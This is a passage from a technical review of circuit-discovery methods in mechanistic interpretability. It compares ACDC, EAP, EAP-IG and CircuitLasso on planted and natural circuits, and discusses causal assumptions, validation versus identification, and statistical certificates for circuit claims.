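Suppose a planted circuit has four edges and a method returns five, three of them correct. Its precision, the share of returned edges that are true, is 3/5. Its recall, the share of true edges that it returned, is 3/4. The structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of edges that must be added, deleted or reversed to turn the returned graph into the true one. The order of components rules out reversals, so the SHD here is two false edges plus one missed edge, or 3.

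These scores depend on where the method sets its threshold. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) avoids this by scoring the whole ranking of edges. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false edge, so random rankings average 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. When true edges are rare, precision can be poor even if the AUROC is good. If 10 of 1,000 edges are true, an AUROC of 0.8 means an average of 198 false edges rank above each true one.

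### Results on planted circuits

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods by AUROC on 16 models. ACDC did significantly better than EAP, and better than learned masks on nodes (p ≈ 0.0004). It also did better than learned masks on edges, but only narrowly. A randomly drawn ACDC score was higher than one from learned masks on edges with probability 0.54, and higher than one from EAP with probability 0.91. The difference between ACDC and EAP-IG was not significant (p ≈ 0.10). Gupta and colleagues take this to mean that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but 16 models are too few to rule out a modest difference.

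EAP's poor result may come partly from how the models were trained. The gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until the models passed every swap test. Small gradients would hurt EAP more than EAP-IG, which averages several gradients.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, trained another model with a planted IOI circuit for the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The rest of the benchmark's circuit track uses four ordinary language models, whose true circuits nobody knows. There it measures the normalised circuit faithfulness score f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and computes two areas:

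- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under f, so higher is better.
- The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between f and 1, so lower is better.

A circuit can outperform the full model if it omits components that lower the model's performance. CPR rewards this, and exact patching had a CPR of 2.30 on IOI in GPT-2 small. CMD instead penalises circuits for outperforming the model.

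| Method | AUROC, planted IOI | CMD, GPT-2 small IOI | CMD, Qwen-2.5 IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP, patched activations | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned edge masks | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

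The method with the best CMD on GPT-2 small was the worst at finding the planted circuit. EAP with mean ablation was second best at finding it, but its CMD on GPT-2 small was about ten times that of the other gradient methods. A good CMD is therefore weak evidence that a method has recovered the right circuit. The two scores come from different models, though, so they don't prove that a circuit can match a model's behaviour while having the wrong edges.

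Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did poorly because they had to run it on fewer examples and because it scores edges one at a time. Neither explanation obviously accounts for a score of 0.28. If redundancy merely hid the true edges, we would expect a score near 0.5. Some of the gap below 0.5 may be noise, since random rankings averaged 0.44 on this one model.

Newer entries have improved the scores on ordinary models. In the *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, an ensemble that averages the scores of four methods reached a CPR of 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. Another entry resampled the training prompts and discarded edges whose effects kept changing sign. Its CMD on IOI was 0.02 in GPT-2 small and 0.01 in Qwen-2.5, but its CMD on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP.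 The results table has no planted-circuit scores for the new entries.

Two papers from 2026 also report results on ordinary models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tests RelP on Llama-3.1. This method changes how gradients pass through the model, and it had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two. *Circuit Fingerprints* finds circuits from the geometry of answer tokens and scores about as well as EAP and EAP-IG.

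### CircuitLasso: causal discovery without interventions

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, apply a causal discovery method almost directly. CircuitLasso runs the model on a set of prompts, stores the activations and predicts each component's activations from those of earlier components. It never ablates or patches anything. It chooses the weights A to minimise

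‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ Σ |aᵢⱼ|.

X has one row per neuron and one column per prompt, with activations averaged over token positions. The weight aᵢⱼ measures how much neuron i contributes to the prediction of neuron j, and must be 0 unless i comes from an earlier component. The first term is the squared prediction error. The second, the lasso penalty, sets weak weights to exactly zero, and λ controls how many.

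Because the order is imposed, CircuitLasso cannot gain from sorting variables by variance, which has made similar algorithms look good on simulated data.

Yin and colleagues tested it on InterpBench's 16 main synthetic cases and its IOI model. The first row below gives the SHD of a method that returns no edges, which equals the number of true edges.

| Method | Mean SHD, 16 synthetic cases | Mean SHD, with IOI | Precision | Recall | Seconds per case |
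|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edges | 3.31 | – | – | 0 | – |
| EAP | 3.08 | 3.61 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 33.7 |
| EAP-IG | 2.19 | 2.98 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 49.1 |
| CircuitLasso, linear | 2.35 | 3.16 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 16.3 |
| CircuitLasso, nonlinear | 2.06 | 2.84 | – | – | about 60 |

Precision and recall are given only for the synthetic cases. Yin and colleagues say the linear version matches EAP-IG's accuracy in a third of the run time. On the synthetic cases, its mean SHD equalled EAP-IG's in 12, was higher (worse) in four and was never lower. In three of those four, it found no true edges, while EAP-IG found one. The averages imply that on IOI the linear version and EAP-IG each made about 16 errors, while plain EAP made about 12.

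All of the methods look less impressive when compared with returning no edges, which already gives a low SHD because nine of the 16 circuits have only two edges. EAP is barely better than this baseline on average, and EAP-IG finds only about half of the true edges. On five of the two-edge circuits, all three methods in the error breakdown (EAP, EAP-IG and linear CircuitLasso) found one edge and missed the other. This uniformity may be due more to the benchmark or the scoring than to the methods.

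The speed advantage also depends on the number of components in the graph. The regression's running time grows roughly with the square of that number, so dividing the model more finely could make the regression slower than EAP-IG.

### Why a regression works, and when it can't

In the cancelling triangle, regressing Y on both X and M gives weights of −1 and 0.5, which are the true direct effects, and so recovers the edge that PC deleted. This works because M has its own noise, so X and M do not always vary together. In a transformer, differences between prompts can serve the same purpose as this noise, as long as they affect the earlier components differently.

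Regression can't separate the effects of two heads that always give the same output. In the example with heads A and B, the later head C output 2 whenever they both output 1, so any weights a and b with a + b = 2 predict C perfectly. Adding an L1 penalty doesn't determine the weights either, because |a| + |b| is 2 for every such pair in which neither weight is negative.

The problem is almost as bad when A and B are nearly equal. If they differ on 1% of prompts, a sample of 50 prompts has about a 60% chance of containing no difference. Even in a larger sample, the credit each head gets depends on the few prompts where they differ, and the error from treating a nonlinear network as linear can outweigh the effect of those prompts.

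Yin and colleagues do not claim that their method identifies the circuit. The theorems that would support such a claim need three assumptions, none of which holds exactly here:

- **No hidden common causes.** The residual stream also carries the outputs of components that the regression leaves out.
- **Independent noise.** Activations are exact functions of the prompt, so the residuals are errors of the linear approximation and may depend on the parents.
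- **Linear equations.** Attention, LayerNorm and MLPs are nonlinear.

They aim only to recover which components depend on which, and warn against reading the weights as causal effects. Even recovering these dependences relies on their claim that a real dependence generically gives a non-zero linear weight. The XOR of two fair coins is an exception, since the best linear weight on each input is zero. The claim resembles the measure-zero defence of causal faithfulness, and Andersen's objection to that defence also applies here.

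### From planted circuits to natural ones

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case analysis, arguing that methods that fail on it will not give faithful results in large language models. But a method can also fail because of a peculiarity in how the circuit was planted, and EAP may be a counterexample to their claim. It did poorly on InterpBench, perhaps because of the tiny gradients, but its CMD on several ordinary models is close to the best.

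Success on planted circuits is also hard to extrapolate to natural ones, because planted circuits stand out far more clearly. In InterpBench's IOI model, swapping a component in the circuit changed the answer on 48% to 100% of inputs, while swapping one outside it changed the answer on at most 0.1%. In GPT-2 small, the averages were 2.8% for components in the published circuit and 0.9% for those outside it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the natural circuit may be more spread out or more redundant.

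The InterpBench models are also very small, and each performs a single algorithmic task, so the circuit does not have to share components with other behaviours. Training penalises components outside the circuit if they affect the output, which discourages cancelling pairs among them, and the training of the later models also discourages backups. A high score therefore shows that a method can find a compact, isolated circuit, but not that it would find the negative name movers and backup heads in GPT-2 small.

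## Which assumptions does a circuit claim need, and can they be tested?

Ordinary language models have no circuit known in advance to check an answer against, so claims about their circuits rest on assumptions. Most assumptions in causal discovery have a counterpart for circuits. Several are easier to satisfy or check in a neural network, because the investigator can run it on any prompt and change any component.

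| Causal discovery | Counterpart for circuits | Status | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The graph is acyclic, and some methods need its order | Components run in a fixed order | Holds by construction | None needed |
| Causal Markov condition | A component depends on the prompt only through its inputs | Holds by construction | None needed |
| No hidden common causes | The graph includes everything that carries task information | Holds for the full computation graph; can fail for learned features or partial graphs | Add what is missing as a node and ablate it |
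| Causal faithfulness | Edges with small individual effects also have small joint effects | Assumed during the search | Ablate excluded edges together, and knock out parts of the circuit |
| An intervention changes only its target | The same, and the ablated model still works as it normally does | The first part holds by construction; the second is assumed | Vary the strength of the ablation and the replacement value |
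| All data come from one population | The prompts and reference values fit the claim | Chosen by the investigator; anything beyond them is assumed | Repeat with other prompts and reference values |
| Independence tests give the right answer | The measured score is close to its true average | Testable | Compute confidence bounds |

### Assumptions about the graph

Investigators don't need to test for acyclicity as long as they don't merge components from different layers. Suppose a head in layer 2 feeds an MLP in layer 3, which feeds a head in layer 4. Treating the two heads as one node would create a cycle between that node and the MLP.

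The causal Markov condition follows from having a structural causal model. Kugler and colleagues point out that assuming such a model for the chosen variables is a substantial commitment. For a neural network, the code supplies the model. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes a network as a structural causal model whose only source of randomness is the input.

Hidden causes are absent from the full computation graph but can return when researchers simplify it. Many circuits use features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The sum is only approximate, so

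activation = sum of features + reconstruction error.

The error at one layer can affect several features at the next, so it is a hidden common cause if the graph omits it. An investigator can add the error as a node and ablate it. A large effect would show that the features miss something relevant to the task, but it would not identify what they miss.

The dictionary of features may also be incomplete or arbitrary. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) cites an experiment by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model.

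More data don't necessarily help when part of the system is hidden. A study by He and colleagues examined small networks of noisy units with two unrecorded units. The recorded activity depended only on the product of the hidden units' reliabilities, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.8 therefore gave the same data as 0.5 and 0.64, however long the recording. Intervening to set one hidden unit distinguished the two cases.

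### Assumptions about effects, interventions and prompts

Searches that score edges one at a time must assume a counterpart of causal faithfulness, because they drop edges whose individual effects are small. Kugler and colleagues call causal faithfulness untestable. That is true of violations like the cancelling triangle if one has only observational data. In a network, however, the investigator can test a finished circuit with joint and adversarial ablations. These tests can reveal a violation but can't rule one out, since nobody can try every set of edges.

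Overwriting one head's output leaves the functions of all other components unchanged, but it may give those components inputs they would never receive in normal use. Varying the strength of the ablation and the replacement value can help test whether a result depends on such inputs. Self-repair in the IOI circuit persisted under both changes.

An intervention can also have the expected effect for the wrong reason. Lin and Liu describe a 2024 experiment by Makelov and colleagues, who patched a direction that seemed to encode a known feature and saw the expected change in behaviour. Activating an orthogonal direction in the same subspace produced the same change. The first result therefore didn't show that the model normally uses the patched direction.

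An explanation can look good or bad depending on which interventions are used to test it. Asiaee took a network that recognises handwritten digits and kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. Asiaee then swapped in activations from a second image, in both the reduced network and the original, and checked whether their predictions still agreed. Each retained neuron had a fixed probability of being swapped.

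| Neurons kept | Agreement, 10% swapped | Agreement, 50% swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Those with the most variable activations | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| A random half | 95.4% | 52.1% |

Under mild swaps, even a random half of the neurons matched the full network more than 95% of the time, so 95% agreement would be weak evidence that an investigator had found the right neurons.

### Validation and identification

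Lin and Liu argue that interpretability papers often report a validation score where they should state the assumptions behind a causal claim. A validation score, such as circuit faithfulness, measures what happened when the researchers intervened. That result supports one mechanism over its rivals only under certain conditions, called identification assumptions.

For the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Asiaee restored the clean activations of five different sets of 3 to 13 heads. Restoring each set recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of the clean behaviour on average, and about 100 to 120 samples per set were enough to establish with 95% confidence that recovery was at least 90%. The scores are reliable, but they don't show which set, if any, is the circuit. Asiaee accordingly describes the method as solving a problem of estimation and leaving identification open.

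Lin and Liu audited ten papers, chosen to cover several methods, to see how common the substitution is. One person coded these papers. Two people then independently coded 30 papers from only their abstracts and basic details such as venue and year. In the table, kappa measures how far the coders agreed beyond chance, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Question | Ten papers | Agreement on 30 papers | Kappa |
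|---|---|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim? | 2 explicitly, 8 implicitly | 80% | 0.56 |
| Does the paper state its identification assumptions? | 0 in a separate section, 6 partly, 4 not at all | 57% | 0.26 |
| Does it include a test that could prove an assumption false? | 0 yes, 3 partly, 7 no | 77% | 0.52 |
| Does it use a validation score in place of such assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no | 77% | 0.43 |

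Lin and Liu found that 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a validation score as a substitute, depending on how disagreements were resolved. The count of 19 included all six papers on sparse autoencoders and two of the seven on activation patching. Another coder later relabelled the 30 papers, and the new labels for disclosure of assumptions matched the settled ones barely better than chance (kappa 0.08).

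Lin and Liu put most weight on the finding that none of the 30 papers had a section on identification assumptions. But a reader can't tell from an abstract whether the main text has such a section, so the evidence comes from the ten papers. Lin and Liu acknowledge that neither audit is an estimate of how common the problem is in the field.

A reader who looks for an explicit list of assumptions can also miss a paper that tests them under another name. For example, Wang and colleagues reported backup name movers in the IOI circuit. These are parallel pathways, and their completeness test can reveal others that the circuit omits. Lin and Liu nevertheless write that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the possibility of parallel pathways.

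*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from a pilot study of 186 claims in 50 papers. The wording of roughly half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence for them. This count depends on how we interpret verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use without intending a causal claim.

Lin and Liu propose that a paper with a causal claim should:

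1. state in the abstract that the claim is causal
2. name the strategy that identifies the cause
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each
4. give a test or sensitivity analysis for each core assumption, or say what finding would count against it
5. explain how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

A claim about the IOI circuit would need to assume, among other things, that the circuit contains every relevant pathway, that patching doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and that the logit difference measures the right behaviour.

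One objection is that interpretability is engineering and doesn't need causal standards. Lin and Liu answer that authors who take this view can avoid causal language. They also expect some authors to write boilerplate about their assumptions, and ask reviewers to look for real tests. Deciding what to do with the assumptions once they are stated is a harder problem. Causal discovery papers routinely state theirs, but Kugler and colleagues find that the field still has no shared standard for choosing between assumptions.

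### What direct access makes unnecessary

Lin and Liu take their norm from econometrics, where researchers usually can't rerun events with one thing changed. An economist estimating the effect of a training programme may have to assume that the people who joined were comparable with those who didn't, and that one person's training doesn't affect another's wages.

Neither assumption is a concern when an investigator ablates a head. The investigator decides which runs get the ablation and can run every prompt with and without it, and separate runs don't affect each other. Lin and Liu ask researchers to state the assumptions their own methods need, not to adopt these two, but direct access to the network leaves fewer assumptions to state.

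Joshi and colleagues distinguish the average effect of an intervention from a counterfactual about one case, such as whether the model would still have answered "Mary" on this prompt without a certain head. They consider counterfactuals largely unverifiable without further supervision, because answering them requires a structural model that specifies what stays fixed. The distinction is weaker for heads and edges, because the network itself is that model and running the same prompt with the head ablated gives the answer.

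The reply is less convincing for concepts such as honesty, because the code defines each head but not which direction in the activations, if any, represents honesty. Joshi and colleagues focus largely on such claims, where the investigator must first find the variable.

Pathway exclusivity is the assumption that patching doesn't activate a dormant route. Researchers with access to a network's internals can test this by holding the later components at their normal outputs, as in the tests for self-repair. Even with full access, they have to measure the network on a finite sample of prompts because, as He and colleagues note, there are too many to test them all.

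### How many interventions does a certificate need?

He and colleagues ask how many interventions it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism with a guaranteed limit on the risk of error. They call the resulting procedure a certificate. If α is the permitted probability of accepting a false claim, the average number of interventions must be at least

log(1/α) / D*,

where log is the natural logarithm. D* is the average information that each intervention provides for telling the actual mechanism apart from the closest one that would make the claim false. If some mechanism would make the claim false but produce identical data, D* is zero and no amount of data is enough.

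An interchange test can be used to measure the size of a circuit. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the test replaces the outputs of a set of attention heads at the last token with their outputs on a second prompt, whose correct answer is the other name. The test succeeds if the model then ranks the second prompt's answer above the first's. The circuit size is the number of heads in the smallest set that succeeds on more than a chosen share τ of prompts.

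If a set's true success rate is μ, the information per run for the claim that μ exceeds τ is

D* = μ log(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − τ)) ≈ (μ − τ)² / (2τ(1 − τ)).

Halving the margin μ − τ therefore roughly quadruples the cost. With τ at 90% and α at 5%, the formula gives these minimums:

| True success rate | Margin | Minimum interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 4 points | about 290 |
| 92% | 2 points | about 1,260 |
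| 91% | 1 point | about 5,200 |
| 90.5% | 0.5 points | about 21,000 |

The certificates that He and colleagues ran in small recurrent networks and GPT-2 models needed 3.5 to 19 times the minimum. The margin that matters is in the success rate, not the circuit's size, so showing that a circuit has at most three heads can take a lot of work even if the investigator would have accepted ten.

Researchers computed exact circuit sizes in 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, trained to tell whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s. All 30 networks reached 100% accuracy. At a threshold of 90%, the circuit had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

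At a 90% threshold, the smallest passing circuit in GPT-2 small had three heads. In five models with the same architecture but different random seeds, it had only two. At a 95% threshold, the circuit size in one of these five models went from two heads to three and back during the second half of training, while the model's accuracy stayed above 97%. A small change in the best pair's success rate can move it across the threshold, so circuit size can jump without any large change in the network.

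These circuits are much smaller than the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues because the test finds only the heads that carry the answer at the last token. It doesn't show how earlier heads determine which name to send there.

Researchers usually measure a circuit's success on a batch of prompts and compare it directly with the threshold. He et al. tested this method on claims that were false by half a percentage point, and it accepted them 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Their certificates never accepted such a claim in 3,600 trials on the language models.

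The number of interventions needed also depends on whether the claim is that some set of heads is enough or that no smaller set is. One successful set is sufficient evidence for the first claim, while the second requires every smaller set to fail. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues certified 220 of 223 claims that a set was enough, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. They had predicted these numbers beforehand, and 89% fell within the predicted 80% ranges. Ruling out every pair of heads took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions per model.

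When both kinds of certificate succeeded, they together gave the exact circuit size. Three models from one family recalled capital cities with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the model with 1.5 billion parameters needed two heads, while the smaller and larger models needed three. Even when the exact size is known, more than one set of heads of that size may work.

Sequential tests can also check many components at once. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* tests whether each feature is causally necessary by comparing runs with and without it. The method limits the expected share of false discoveries among the features it accepts, even when the test results depend on each other.

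### Searches with formal guarantees

Some search methods come with a guarantee. The method in *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) guarantees stability under small changes to the dataset. It deletes examples at random, runs an existing search on the rest, and repeats this many times. It includes a component if the search selects it in more than a share τ of the runs and excludes it if the search rejects it that often. Otherwise it abstains, which leaves the component out of the certified circuit.

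With high confidence, every decision to include or exclude a component stays the same under any r insertions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down,

and p is the probability of deleting each example. If p and τ are both 0.9, r is 4. With p at 0.9, no threshold can give more than 6. A fresh sample of prompts would change nearly all of them at once, which is far outside the guarantee.

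Stability also doesn't imply that the circuit is right or complete. If the search always keeps head A of an OR gate and drops head B, the method certifies both decisions. If it keeps A in half of the runs and B in the other half, the method abstains on both, and the certified circuit contains neither. Still, on language tasks in GPT-2 small, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges at equal or better accuracy, so many of the unstable edges were evidently unnecessary on those tasks.

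Hadad and colleagues require two kinds of proof. For a continuous range of inputs, they connect a copy of the circuit to the network so that both receive the same input. A verification program then proves a limit on how much the two outputs can differ when the excluded components are held at fixed values.

A circuit can be tested over a range of ablation values by running it on one input while the excluded components take the values they would have on any second input from a continuous range. The replacement values therefore always occur together in some real run, but may never occur alongside the circuit's own activations. Across four image datasets, only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed this test. Finding a circuit that provably passed it took 3 to 90 minutes on average.

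Requiring both proofs makes the test monotonic if two conditions hold. First, the range of replacement inputs must include the range of ordinary ones. Second, combining some components' activations from one input with other components' activations from another must always give a state the network could reach by itself. Two heads that are always active or inactive together violate the second condition, because no input makes one active and the other inactive. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification programs can't handle state-of-the-art models.
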